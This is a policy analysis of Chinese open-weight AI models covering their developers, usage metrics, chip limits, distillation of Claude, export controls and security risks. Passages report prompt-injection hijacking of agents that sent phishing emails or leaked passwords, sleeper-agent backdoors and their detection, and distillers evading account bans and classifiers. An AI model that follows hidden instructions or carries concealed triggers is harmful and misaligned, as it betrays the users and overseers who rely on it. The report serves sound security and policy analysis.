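Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Releasing weights suits them because they have too few chips to serve users worldwide and are trying to win users from better-known American rivals. The Chinese government encourages open release, but the companies differ too much in what they publish for a single state plan to explain their releases. Many people use the models, though every available count either misses much of the use or inflates it. By late 2026, shortages of advanced chips and of answers from American models to train on were slowing the development of the next models.

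### The main developers

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and does little besides develop models. It publishes its models and charges some of the lowest prices in the market.

Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, publishes the Qwen models in many sizes but has become more selective. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk, says the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 has the Apache licence, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter version has one that limits commercial use. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's newer Qwen 4 is closed and available only through an API.

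Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, publishes the weights of its Kimi models soon after the models go on sale. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, publishes the weights of its GLM models, and it released those of GLM-5.3 after safety testing.

MiniMax is another start-up that publishes weights. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has published Hy4. The phone maker Xiaomi has published some of its MiMo models.

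RedMonk finds that developers in general now wait longer after announcing a model to publish its weights, and that the reason for waiting has shifted from safety checks to commercial judgement.

### Few chips and little trust abroad

A chip serving customers can't train the next model at the same time. American export controls make the choice between the two uses harder for Chinese companies. In February 2026, Z.ai publicly asked for help with a shortage of computing power, according to Lv and Zhang in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. The same shortage led Moonshot to pause new subscriptions in July, before other companies could serve Kimi K3 on their own chips.

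Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that Chinese developers talk about the chip shortage "all the time", but he doesn't think it fully explains their openness. Meta had plenty of chips when it published Llama. Alibaba itself rents out computing power, so publishing Qwen also gives competing cloud companies something to sell.

Publishing weights also helps Chinese developers reach customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese company. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules, which makes many Americans uneasy. A business can run Qwen on its own machines, or buy access to it from Amazon, without sending its documents to Alibaba, though the model was still trained under those rules.

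That caution has some basis. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing Kimi customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that some of these requests contained sensitive data. Someone running Kimi's weights independently would have avoided this problem. There is less direct evidence that this distrust leads developers to publish, since a company has little reason to advertise that foreigners don't trust its service.

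### Users, recruits and rivals at home

Publishing weights helps a new company persuade people to try its model. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek showed Chinese start-ups how much attention an open release could bring them when they were looking for investors and staff. Developers abroad can test a free model without a contract, and some of them later buy the company's other services.

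American companies left much of the market for open-weight models to Chinese developers. The Manhattan Institute argues that price is the main attraction of Chinese models. It adds that American open releases have been occasional, so a business that adopts one can't count on a successor. Chinese companies have published new versions more regularly.

Recruitment is a plausible motive because Chinese developers can't match American salaries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, puts pay at leading Chinese developers at roughly one-eighth of the American level. Their researchers also have less computing power for experiments. Publishing a model lets them show their work to the world. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing costs the company little and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. But most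 leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions have stayed there, so openness hasn't drawn many of them back.

Competition within China gives companies a further reason to publish. Once DeepSeek gives away a strong model, a rival with a similar one will struggle to attract developers if it keeps its weights private. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at about the time Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, and promised to publish the 2.4-trillion-parameter version soon. The timing is consistent with competition for attention, though Alibaba may have planned the release earlier.

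The pressure to publish weights weakens when a company thinks its model is good enough to sell on its own, or when it needs the money. Alibaba kept Qwen 4 closed even though its competitors were still publishing theirs.

### What the Chinese state wants

On July 17, 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". China also launched an international AI organisation there and promised training and other help to developing countries.

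RedMonk sees open weights as China's way to reach AI supremacy by 2030, and points to state support for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, including through an $8 billion national fund. This support is the strongest evidence for a common plan, because the money gives officials influence, and a company that depends on official goodwill has reason to follow a leader's public advice.

The policy documents are less specific. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's 2017 national AI plan. The plan's drafters could not have known that large language models were coming, and meant open-source development and technology sharing in general. In the 2026 speech, right after openness, Xi raised the need to keep AI secure and controllable. China's main regulation on generative AI also requires the state to give equal weight to development and security. Webster concludes that the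 government has not decided how to balance the two.

The companies' behaviour also doesn't fit a single plan well. DeepSeek released R1 with almost no conditions, Moonshot wants contracts with large hosts, and Alibaba kept its newest flagship closed despite receiving state support. Each choice makes more sense as a response to the company's own business. Lim and Wen (2026) similarly write in *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?* that the split between closed American and open Chinese models arose "not necessarily by geopolitical design", though it suits Xi's message.

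Chinese companies choose whether to publish their weights, but the government could stop them. So far it has allowed the releases and found the results useful. Webster infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, since people in China already communicate on closely monitored platforms. He thinks a serious hacking threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change them.

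### Counting downloads

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in a year, more than those of any other country, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua, a state news agency, attributes the figure to Hugging Face's data. The figure leaves out downloads from other sites, including Chinese ones such as AtomGit. It also counts models of every size, so small models that run on ordinary computers can account for far more of the downloads than a large one such as Kimi K3.

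Xinhua's larger figure, more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, is harder to check. It comes from a July 24, 2026 article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) attributed the same figure to China's industry ministry. Neither article explains which websites the ministry counted or how it treated repeated downloads. The figure was still "more than 10 billion" four months later, so it is probably a milestone rather than a current total.

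Ten billion downloads is more than one for every person on Earth, which shows how poorly downloads measure the number of users. If a company's software starts 50 rented machines a day and each one downloads the model again, that single application would account for 18,250 downloads a year. Downloads can also undercount users, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

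Counts of derivative models show that people have modified the weights. In March 2026, Alibaba's models had more user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined, according to Hugging Face data that Xinhua cites from MIT Technology Review. But these counts don't measure how many users a model has, because one enthusiast can upload dozens of slightly different versions, and a bank that adapts Alibaba's Qwen for its own staff will probably upload none.

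### Counting use

Model routers such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to the model a customer picks, measure use more directly. People's Daily reports that Chinese models on OpenRouter handled 119.1 trillion tokens between November 9 and 15, 2026, their 29th week in first place.

That is about 17 trillion tokens a day. People's Daily puts daily use within China at over 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as much. OpenRouter therefore handles only a small part of the market, and its customers are unusual because they want to switch easily between models.

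A figure about OpenRouter can become a claim about the whole economy as publications repeat it. The Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence calculated that Chinese models' share of companies' token use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. RedMonk quoted the calculation, and @IT reported it under a headline that mentions the AI models companies use but not OpenRouter. A company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic would not appear in the data.

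Tokens also overstate Chinese developers' share of spending, because their models are cheaper. If every Chinese token cost one-fifth as much as every other token, 63% of the tokens would bring in only about 25% of the money:

0.63 × 1 ÷ (0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 5) ≈ 0.25

Some models, including Kimi K3, also use more tokens than others for the same job, which would raise their share on OpenRouter even if they did no more work.

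| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | Whether anyone ran the model, and how many people used one copy |
| Derivative models | Modified versions that people uploaded | Versions that companies keep private |
| Router traffic | Tokens passing through one marketplace | Direct contracts and self-hosting |
| Company surveys | Companies that report using a model | How much each company uses it |

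Nobody counts private use as it happens, because a self-hosted model sends no records to its developer. Researchers can survey companies about it, but respondents may not know which model is inside a product their company bought. For instance, Cursor's customers may not know that its Composer 2 model is based on Kimi.

Known cases show the variety of users better than the totals do. The display maker BOE built a model on Chinese open weights to find defects and plan repairs on its production lines. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, used Qwen to build a model for Southeast Asian languages. Xinhua also lists Malaysia, which announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek, but the announcement doesn't show how much anyone uses the system.

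These measures suggest that Chinese models are the usual choice for people who want open weights, and that they account for a large share of use on at least one important marketplace. The figures don't show that most businesses rely on them.

### The shortage of computing power

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model for users on their own chips, but the developer still has to secure chips for training. Moonshot rents most of its training chips, mainly abroad. On November 19, 2026, a US rule began requiring licences for computing arrangements of this kind above a threshold roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

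Training a model like gpt-oss-120b would take 750 of those chips nearly four months, running continuously. Kimi K3 has more than 20 times as many parameters, so a company that stayed below the threshold would struggle to train a successor to it in a reasonable time.

A person familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then not arrive until the middle of 2027. The Business Times carried the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has looked for capacity in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

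Z.ai was already late, and the new restrictions could delay GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, from its planned release in November 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

Chinese chips are a partial substitute. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, which means rewriting programs made for Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

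| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit calculations per second | 2 quadrillion | 50 quadrillion |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB per second | 19–22 TB per second |

Nvidia's chip is 25 times as fast as Huawei's at calculation but only about five times as fast at reading memory. Training depends heavily on calculation, while producing an answer token by token often depends more on memory speed. Huawei's chips may therefore be more useful for serving finished models than for training new ones. That would ease the shortage of chips for serving models, which encourages developers to publish their weights, but would do little about the shortage of training chips that delays new models.

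### Fake accounts and Claude's answers

Chinese developers have also saved computing power by training on the answers of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

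The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

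Anthropic identified the companies partly from internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The requests were for different kinds of training material. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer, and to grade answers so that the scores could guide reinforcement learning. It also collected inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

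In September 2026, Anthropic reported much larger numbers and named four more companies: Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with later ones from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Period | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
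| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

### The developers' answers

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. Alibaba had not responded either when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported an earlier accusation against it in June. Moonshot did defend Kimi K3, telling China's National Business Daily in July that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture.

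The Chinese government replied more fully after US agencies, including the FBI, issued a warning on September 8 that named six Chinese developers. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

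Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique, but accuses these companies of using fake accounts and breaking its terms of service. The ministry's answer doesn't address that part of the accusation, which is the most specific. However, outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article from February, considers the gain from DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges would total 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. By comparison, one stage of training for the open American model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens.

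Interconnects still doubts that distillation is crucial. Copying answers doesn't always help and sometimes makes the student model worse. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to attempt tasks itself, which takes most of the computing power. However, the article predates Anthropic's September figures. DeepSeek's July total was about 80 times the number that seemed negligible in February.

There is less evidence about particular models. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no proof that distillation explained K3's performance, and some pointed to its technical innovations. Moonshot could have both collected millions of Claude's answers and designed a better architecture, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

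### The defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) estimates that new measures cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. The measures mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, because a model trained on Claude's outputs can learn more from that reasoning than from the answer alone. Alibaba had allegedly added the same instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

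The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, to block attempts to extract that data. Anthropic also bans persistent abusers, caps their use or charges them for blocked requests. The company says it has given up significant revenue by turning this traffic away.

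Even a 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller than the measured one.

Reuters' reporting suggests that the defences work to some extent. One of its sources blamed better safeguards for part of GLM-5.5's delay, and another said they had slowed Moonshot. These sources are anonymous, and it is hard to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the chip shortage.

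Distillers can also look for easier targets. Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, found its defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. According to The Business Times, Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. One company's defences can make distillation harder, but they can't end it while others sell access to models that are nearly as good.

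## What leverage Chinese open models give China

In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, and that China intended this. Neither Beijing nor the developer can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. Beijing's leverage would have to come from controlling future versions, receiving data through Chinese-hosted services, slanting a model's answers or hiding harmful behaviour in the weights. Companies can protect themselves from some of these much more easily than from others.

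### The comparison with Huawei

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese open models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committees warn that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

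Chinese open models give China leverage only if foreign companies use them for work that matters and cannot replace them cheaply. China must also be able to withhold or corrupt something those companies need, and be willing to accept the consequences.

The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, which used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. A company that picked Kimi for those reasons could switch if another model served it better.

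The Huawei comparison is weaker on replacement. Carriers had to send crews to take equipment off masts, whereas a company can often point its software at a different model. China's power also depends on where the model runs:

| What China might do | Company runs the weights itself | Company uses a non-Chinese host | Company uses the Chinese developer's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold future versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
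| Cut off the current version | No | Only if the host needs a contract | Yes |
| Collect the company's data | Only if the model has tools that can send it out | Only if the model has tools that can send it out | Yes |
| Slant the answers | Yes, but only before release | Yes, but only before release | Yes, at any time |
| Hide harmful behaviour | Yes, but only before release | Yes, but only before release | Yes, at any time |

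The middle column refers to the contract that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to sign. If Beijing pressed Moonshot to end those contracts, big American hosts might have to stop selling K3, but they could still offer the smaller Qwen models, which are under the Apache licence.

Changing servers doesn't remove a slant or a hidden behaviour from a Chinese model, because both are in the weights. China tech expert Samm Sacks's argument that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, reported in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, is therefore right about data but not about these risks.

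### If China stopped publishing tomorrow

Suppose China banned all new open releases on December 6, 2026, while an American company was running Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented servers and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 on servers it owns.

On the first day, the company loses nothing it already has, because both models still work as before and at the same cost. If China also cut foreign access to Moonshot's own API, customers of that API would be worse off, but they could send their requests to another company hosting K3.1 Pro.

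After six months, the company would notice that closed models had moved ahead. The best open-weight capability was already 93 days old on December 3. If nobody published anything better, it would be about nine months old by early June.

Somebody probably would publish something better. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out 175 days after a closed model first reached its level. If American open developers stayed that far behind, they would match K3.1 Pro 175 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached its level:

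September 1, 2026 + 175 days = February 23, 2027

After that date, the company could download an American model at least as good as its Kimi. It would then be about 175 days behind the closed frontier at each release, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. On these figures, the ban would set the company back by less than four months.

That estimate rests on one American model, and the ban could change what American developers do. Without Chinese competition, Amazon might see less reason to publish its models, and companies like Cursor would have no new Kimi models to build on. But American developers of open models would have many more potential customers. Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* names Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI as possible suppliers. The House committees found that the US had no competitive open-weight alternative, but they published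 that finding 11 days before Amazon released Ergo.

If the frontier kept its recent pace, after two years it would have risen by 28 points on Epoch AI's index, three and a half times the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. The old Kimi could still sort customer complaints, but a programming tool built on it would lose users to tools with newer models. By then, the company's position would depend mostly on whether anyone outside China was still publishing strong models.

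### What switching would cost

A company that wants to switch models mainly has to rewrite its prompts and test the replacement if it uses the current model unmodified. If it has fine-tuned the current model, it must also repeat the training on the new one, but it still has the data.

If the retraining took a week on two servers, which Spheron rents for $53.92 an hour each, the computing would cost about $18,000. Four engineers at $20,000 a month each would add $160,000 if they spent two months on the change. Cursor would pay far more, because it trained Composer 2 on a large body of text before starting on programming tasks.

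The price of a replacement model could matter more than the switch itself. At list prices, 10 billion output tokens a month cost $100,000 with K3.1 Pro and $500,000 with Fable 5.1, so a company that switched to Fable would pay an extra $4.8 million a year. But it could keep running K3.1 Pro until a better model was worth the extra money, so China couldn't force it to pay the higher price immediately.

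Uren worries more that cheap Chinese models will leave American developers unable to compete. China could then stop publishing models once its customers had no alternative. Those customers would be dependent on China, but only if the American developers failed first, and so far their revenue has grown while free models have been available. Chinese developers would also have to pay for years of expensive training while charging very little.

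### The draft export controls

China has begun to build a legal means of withholding models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, China would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

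The core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any of three thresholds. The table applies them to a new, unreleased model of Kimi K3's size.

| Threshold | Would the model meet it? |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | Probably not |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes, with 2.8 trillion |
| A place in the global top ten | Probably, depending on the ranking |

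A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, reaching the first threshold would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is about ten times the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot reported using for Kimi K2. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

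The top-ten test is much vaguer. It covers overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking. ChinaTalk points out that a high place in one narrow category could be enough.

Reports differ on which models the size threshold covers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) applies it only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. ChinaTalk and two law firms treat models trained on important data as a separate entry in the catalogue. On their reading, a new model of K3's size would need a licence whatever data Moonshot used.

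Getting the licence might be easy. The commerce ministry told Xinhua that companies releasing technology as open source would get automatic licences and could go ahead almost as soon as they reported the export. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which should cover the published weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro. The analyst Alex Colville, cited in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), thought it remained unclear what the quick procedure would mean in practice.

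Even an automatic licence gives officials a point at which they can stop a release. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it could close off the supply of models, though it is not doing so.

The consultation on the rules closed on November 15. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal whose scope was unsettled, and China appears to have issued no final version by early December.

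However, a temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the exports that companies must register include licensing a model's weights to a foreign user. In October, Inc. Russia reported that it was unknown whether the duty would apply to the weights of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. The duty didn't prevent Moonshot from publishing them on November 4, 19 days after it took effect.

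### Who the rules would affect

ChinaTalk identifies only four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, so these thresholds could apply to it only because of its ranking. The next generation is likely to be larger. Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 would have about 3 trillion parameters, and Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

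Developers could respond by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters. According to ChinaTalk, they also have a reason to publish quickly, because a model published before the rules take effect would be exempt.

The rules restrict Chinese-hosted services less than downloads. Moonshot would not need an export licence to sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Colville thinks the paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies.

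If so, some customers might use Moonshot's own service instead of waiting for an American host, which would give China more power over them.

The ministry cites security as a reason for the controls. The proposed bans cover AI that writes and varies malicious code, which officials say attackers could use against critical infrastructure. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 instead presents the list as a bargaining tool against American chip controls. That reading has a precedent. China added algorithms to the same catalogue in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

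In recent years, the catalogue has mostly covered industries that other countries can't easily do without, such as rare-earth processing and magnets. Models would give China less leverage, because a company needs to download a model only once, while a factory needs more magnets for every batch of motors. A ban on new models would hurt users slowly, giving them time to find alternatives.

### Censored and slanted answers

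A developer can influence people through a model's answers without withholding anything. In November 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and measured how many Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. Agreement was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, DeepSeek R1-0528 was about as censored as Kimi K2 Thinking.

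CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. It later expanded its set of questions, so these scores aren't comparable with those from its later evaluation.

These results matter most to Chinese speakers outside mainland China and to products that answer questions about history or politics. They matter much less to a company like DoorDash that uses Kimi for simple internal tasks. A school that gave pupils a tutor built on Kimi would have more reason to worry, especially if the pupils wrote in Chinese.

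Once a model has been downloaded, only the person holding the copy can change its slant. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. Most users won't retrain a model, and many won't know which answers need correcting.

Political training may also have side effects on a model's other work. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that the model might have picked up the association by accident while learning to follow Chinese content rules, and didn't conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws.

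### Hijacked agents

An outsider can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document the agent reads. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.

CAISI tested for hijacking in its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it had not done in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. It put attacks into emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each task. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then tried to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

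CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, so its results apply to companies that host the model themselves. The results also suggest that vulnerability to hijacking is a fault developers can reduce, rather than something inherent in Chinese models. This vulnerability gives Beijing little special leverage, because any criminal who can email the agent can exploit it.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

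A behaviour planted on purpose would be more useful to a government, since only the person who planted it would know what triggers it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 but insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training on examples of it could teach a model to hide it better.

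Having the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour in some simple kinds of model that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't establish that a developer could do the same in a model like Kimi K3.

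A company that holds a model's weights can still try to detect hidden bad behaviour by inspecting the model's internal activity, which a customer of a closed model can't do. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested this on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. A simple classifier, built without using the trigger, gave a prompt that triggered the bad behaviour a higher score than a harmless one more than 99% of the time. However, Anthropic had planted the behaviour itself, and a hostile developer might train a model to evade this kind of check.

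The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss dangerous behaviour in Chinese models. Uren calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy" because the same is true of any AI system. Testing can't rule out hidden behaviour in an American model either, but the Chinese government has more power to make a Chinese developer cooperate, and more reason to want access to an American company's systems.

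DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the hash of each model file and accepts only secure file formats. A matching hash rules out later tampering, and a secure format stops the file from running a program when someone loads it. Neither would reveal behaviour the developer had trained into the weights. Limiting what the model can do offers better protection, because an agent that can't reach customer records can't leak them, whether the cause is a planted trigger, a hijacking or a mistake.

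The developer would also take a risk by planting hidden behaviour, because it could never recall the released copies, and researchers could examine them years later with better tools. One confirmed case would damage trust in every Chinese model, so a government would probably save the method for a valuable target. Hidden behaviour is therefore a greater concern for a defence contractor or a power company than for a food delivery service.

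### Goodwill, standards and chips

China may gain more from sharing its models than from threatening to withhold them. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Lim and Wen describe WAICO as part of an effort to present AI as an "international public good" and to give developing countries an alternative to American leadership. Chinese state media have published commentary accusing the US of building an "AI Iron Curtain".

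The draft export controls would support this effort. The commerce ministry promises easier terms for exports that WAICO members need for training and for sharing technology. Countries outside the organisation might have to wait longer or accept less. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* similarly argues that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it.

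Developers in countries allied with the US also build on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, was the largest Japanese model at its launch. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese developer Abeja built another government-funded model on Qwen. Beijing can't switch off either model, but Japanese engineers who have learned to work with DeepSeek and Qwen may prefer to build on their next versions.

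That familiarity could help China shape technical standards. Homeland Security News Wire reports that China's standards body has started drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. Foreign companies that already build on Qwen would have a practical reason to follow them.

The models could also help Huawei sell abroad if developers tune new models to run best on its chips. But Kimi K3 runs on Nvidia's chips as well, so adopting it doesn't commit a country to Chinese hardware. China also has too few advanced chips to supply many foreign customers.

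Qian is sceptical of arguments like these. She thinks Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and generalise too much from a few examples. She sees the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as separate from the race to build the most capable models.

Her argument is persuasive about that race but less so about diplomacy, where a modest model that a health ministry can afford may be worth more than a better one it can't. Yet the evidence of diplomatic gains is thin. Countries may have joined WAICO for trade or training, so their membership doesn't show that using Qwen or DeepSeek changed any government's policy.

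If Beijing stopped the releases to put pressure on Washington, it would also lose goodwill among the governments it most wants to win over, because it would be going back on Xi's public support for openness.

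## What governments can still control

A government has the most control over an open-weight model before its developer publishes it. It can restrict the chips needed for training or require tests before release. Afterwards it can still give orders to companies that host or use the model, but it has little power over people who keep copies and ignore the law. The United States has focused on restricting chips and left open-weight models out of its testing programme. It has debated many measures against models that are already public but adopted few.

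### Chips and rented computing

The US has restricted sales of advanced data-centre chips to China since the early 2020s. As these controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in these countries.

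On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 of them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites working as a single pool count together, so an operator can't escape the rule by splitting one large cluster between buildings.

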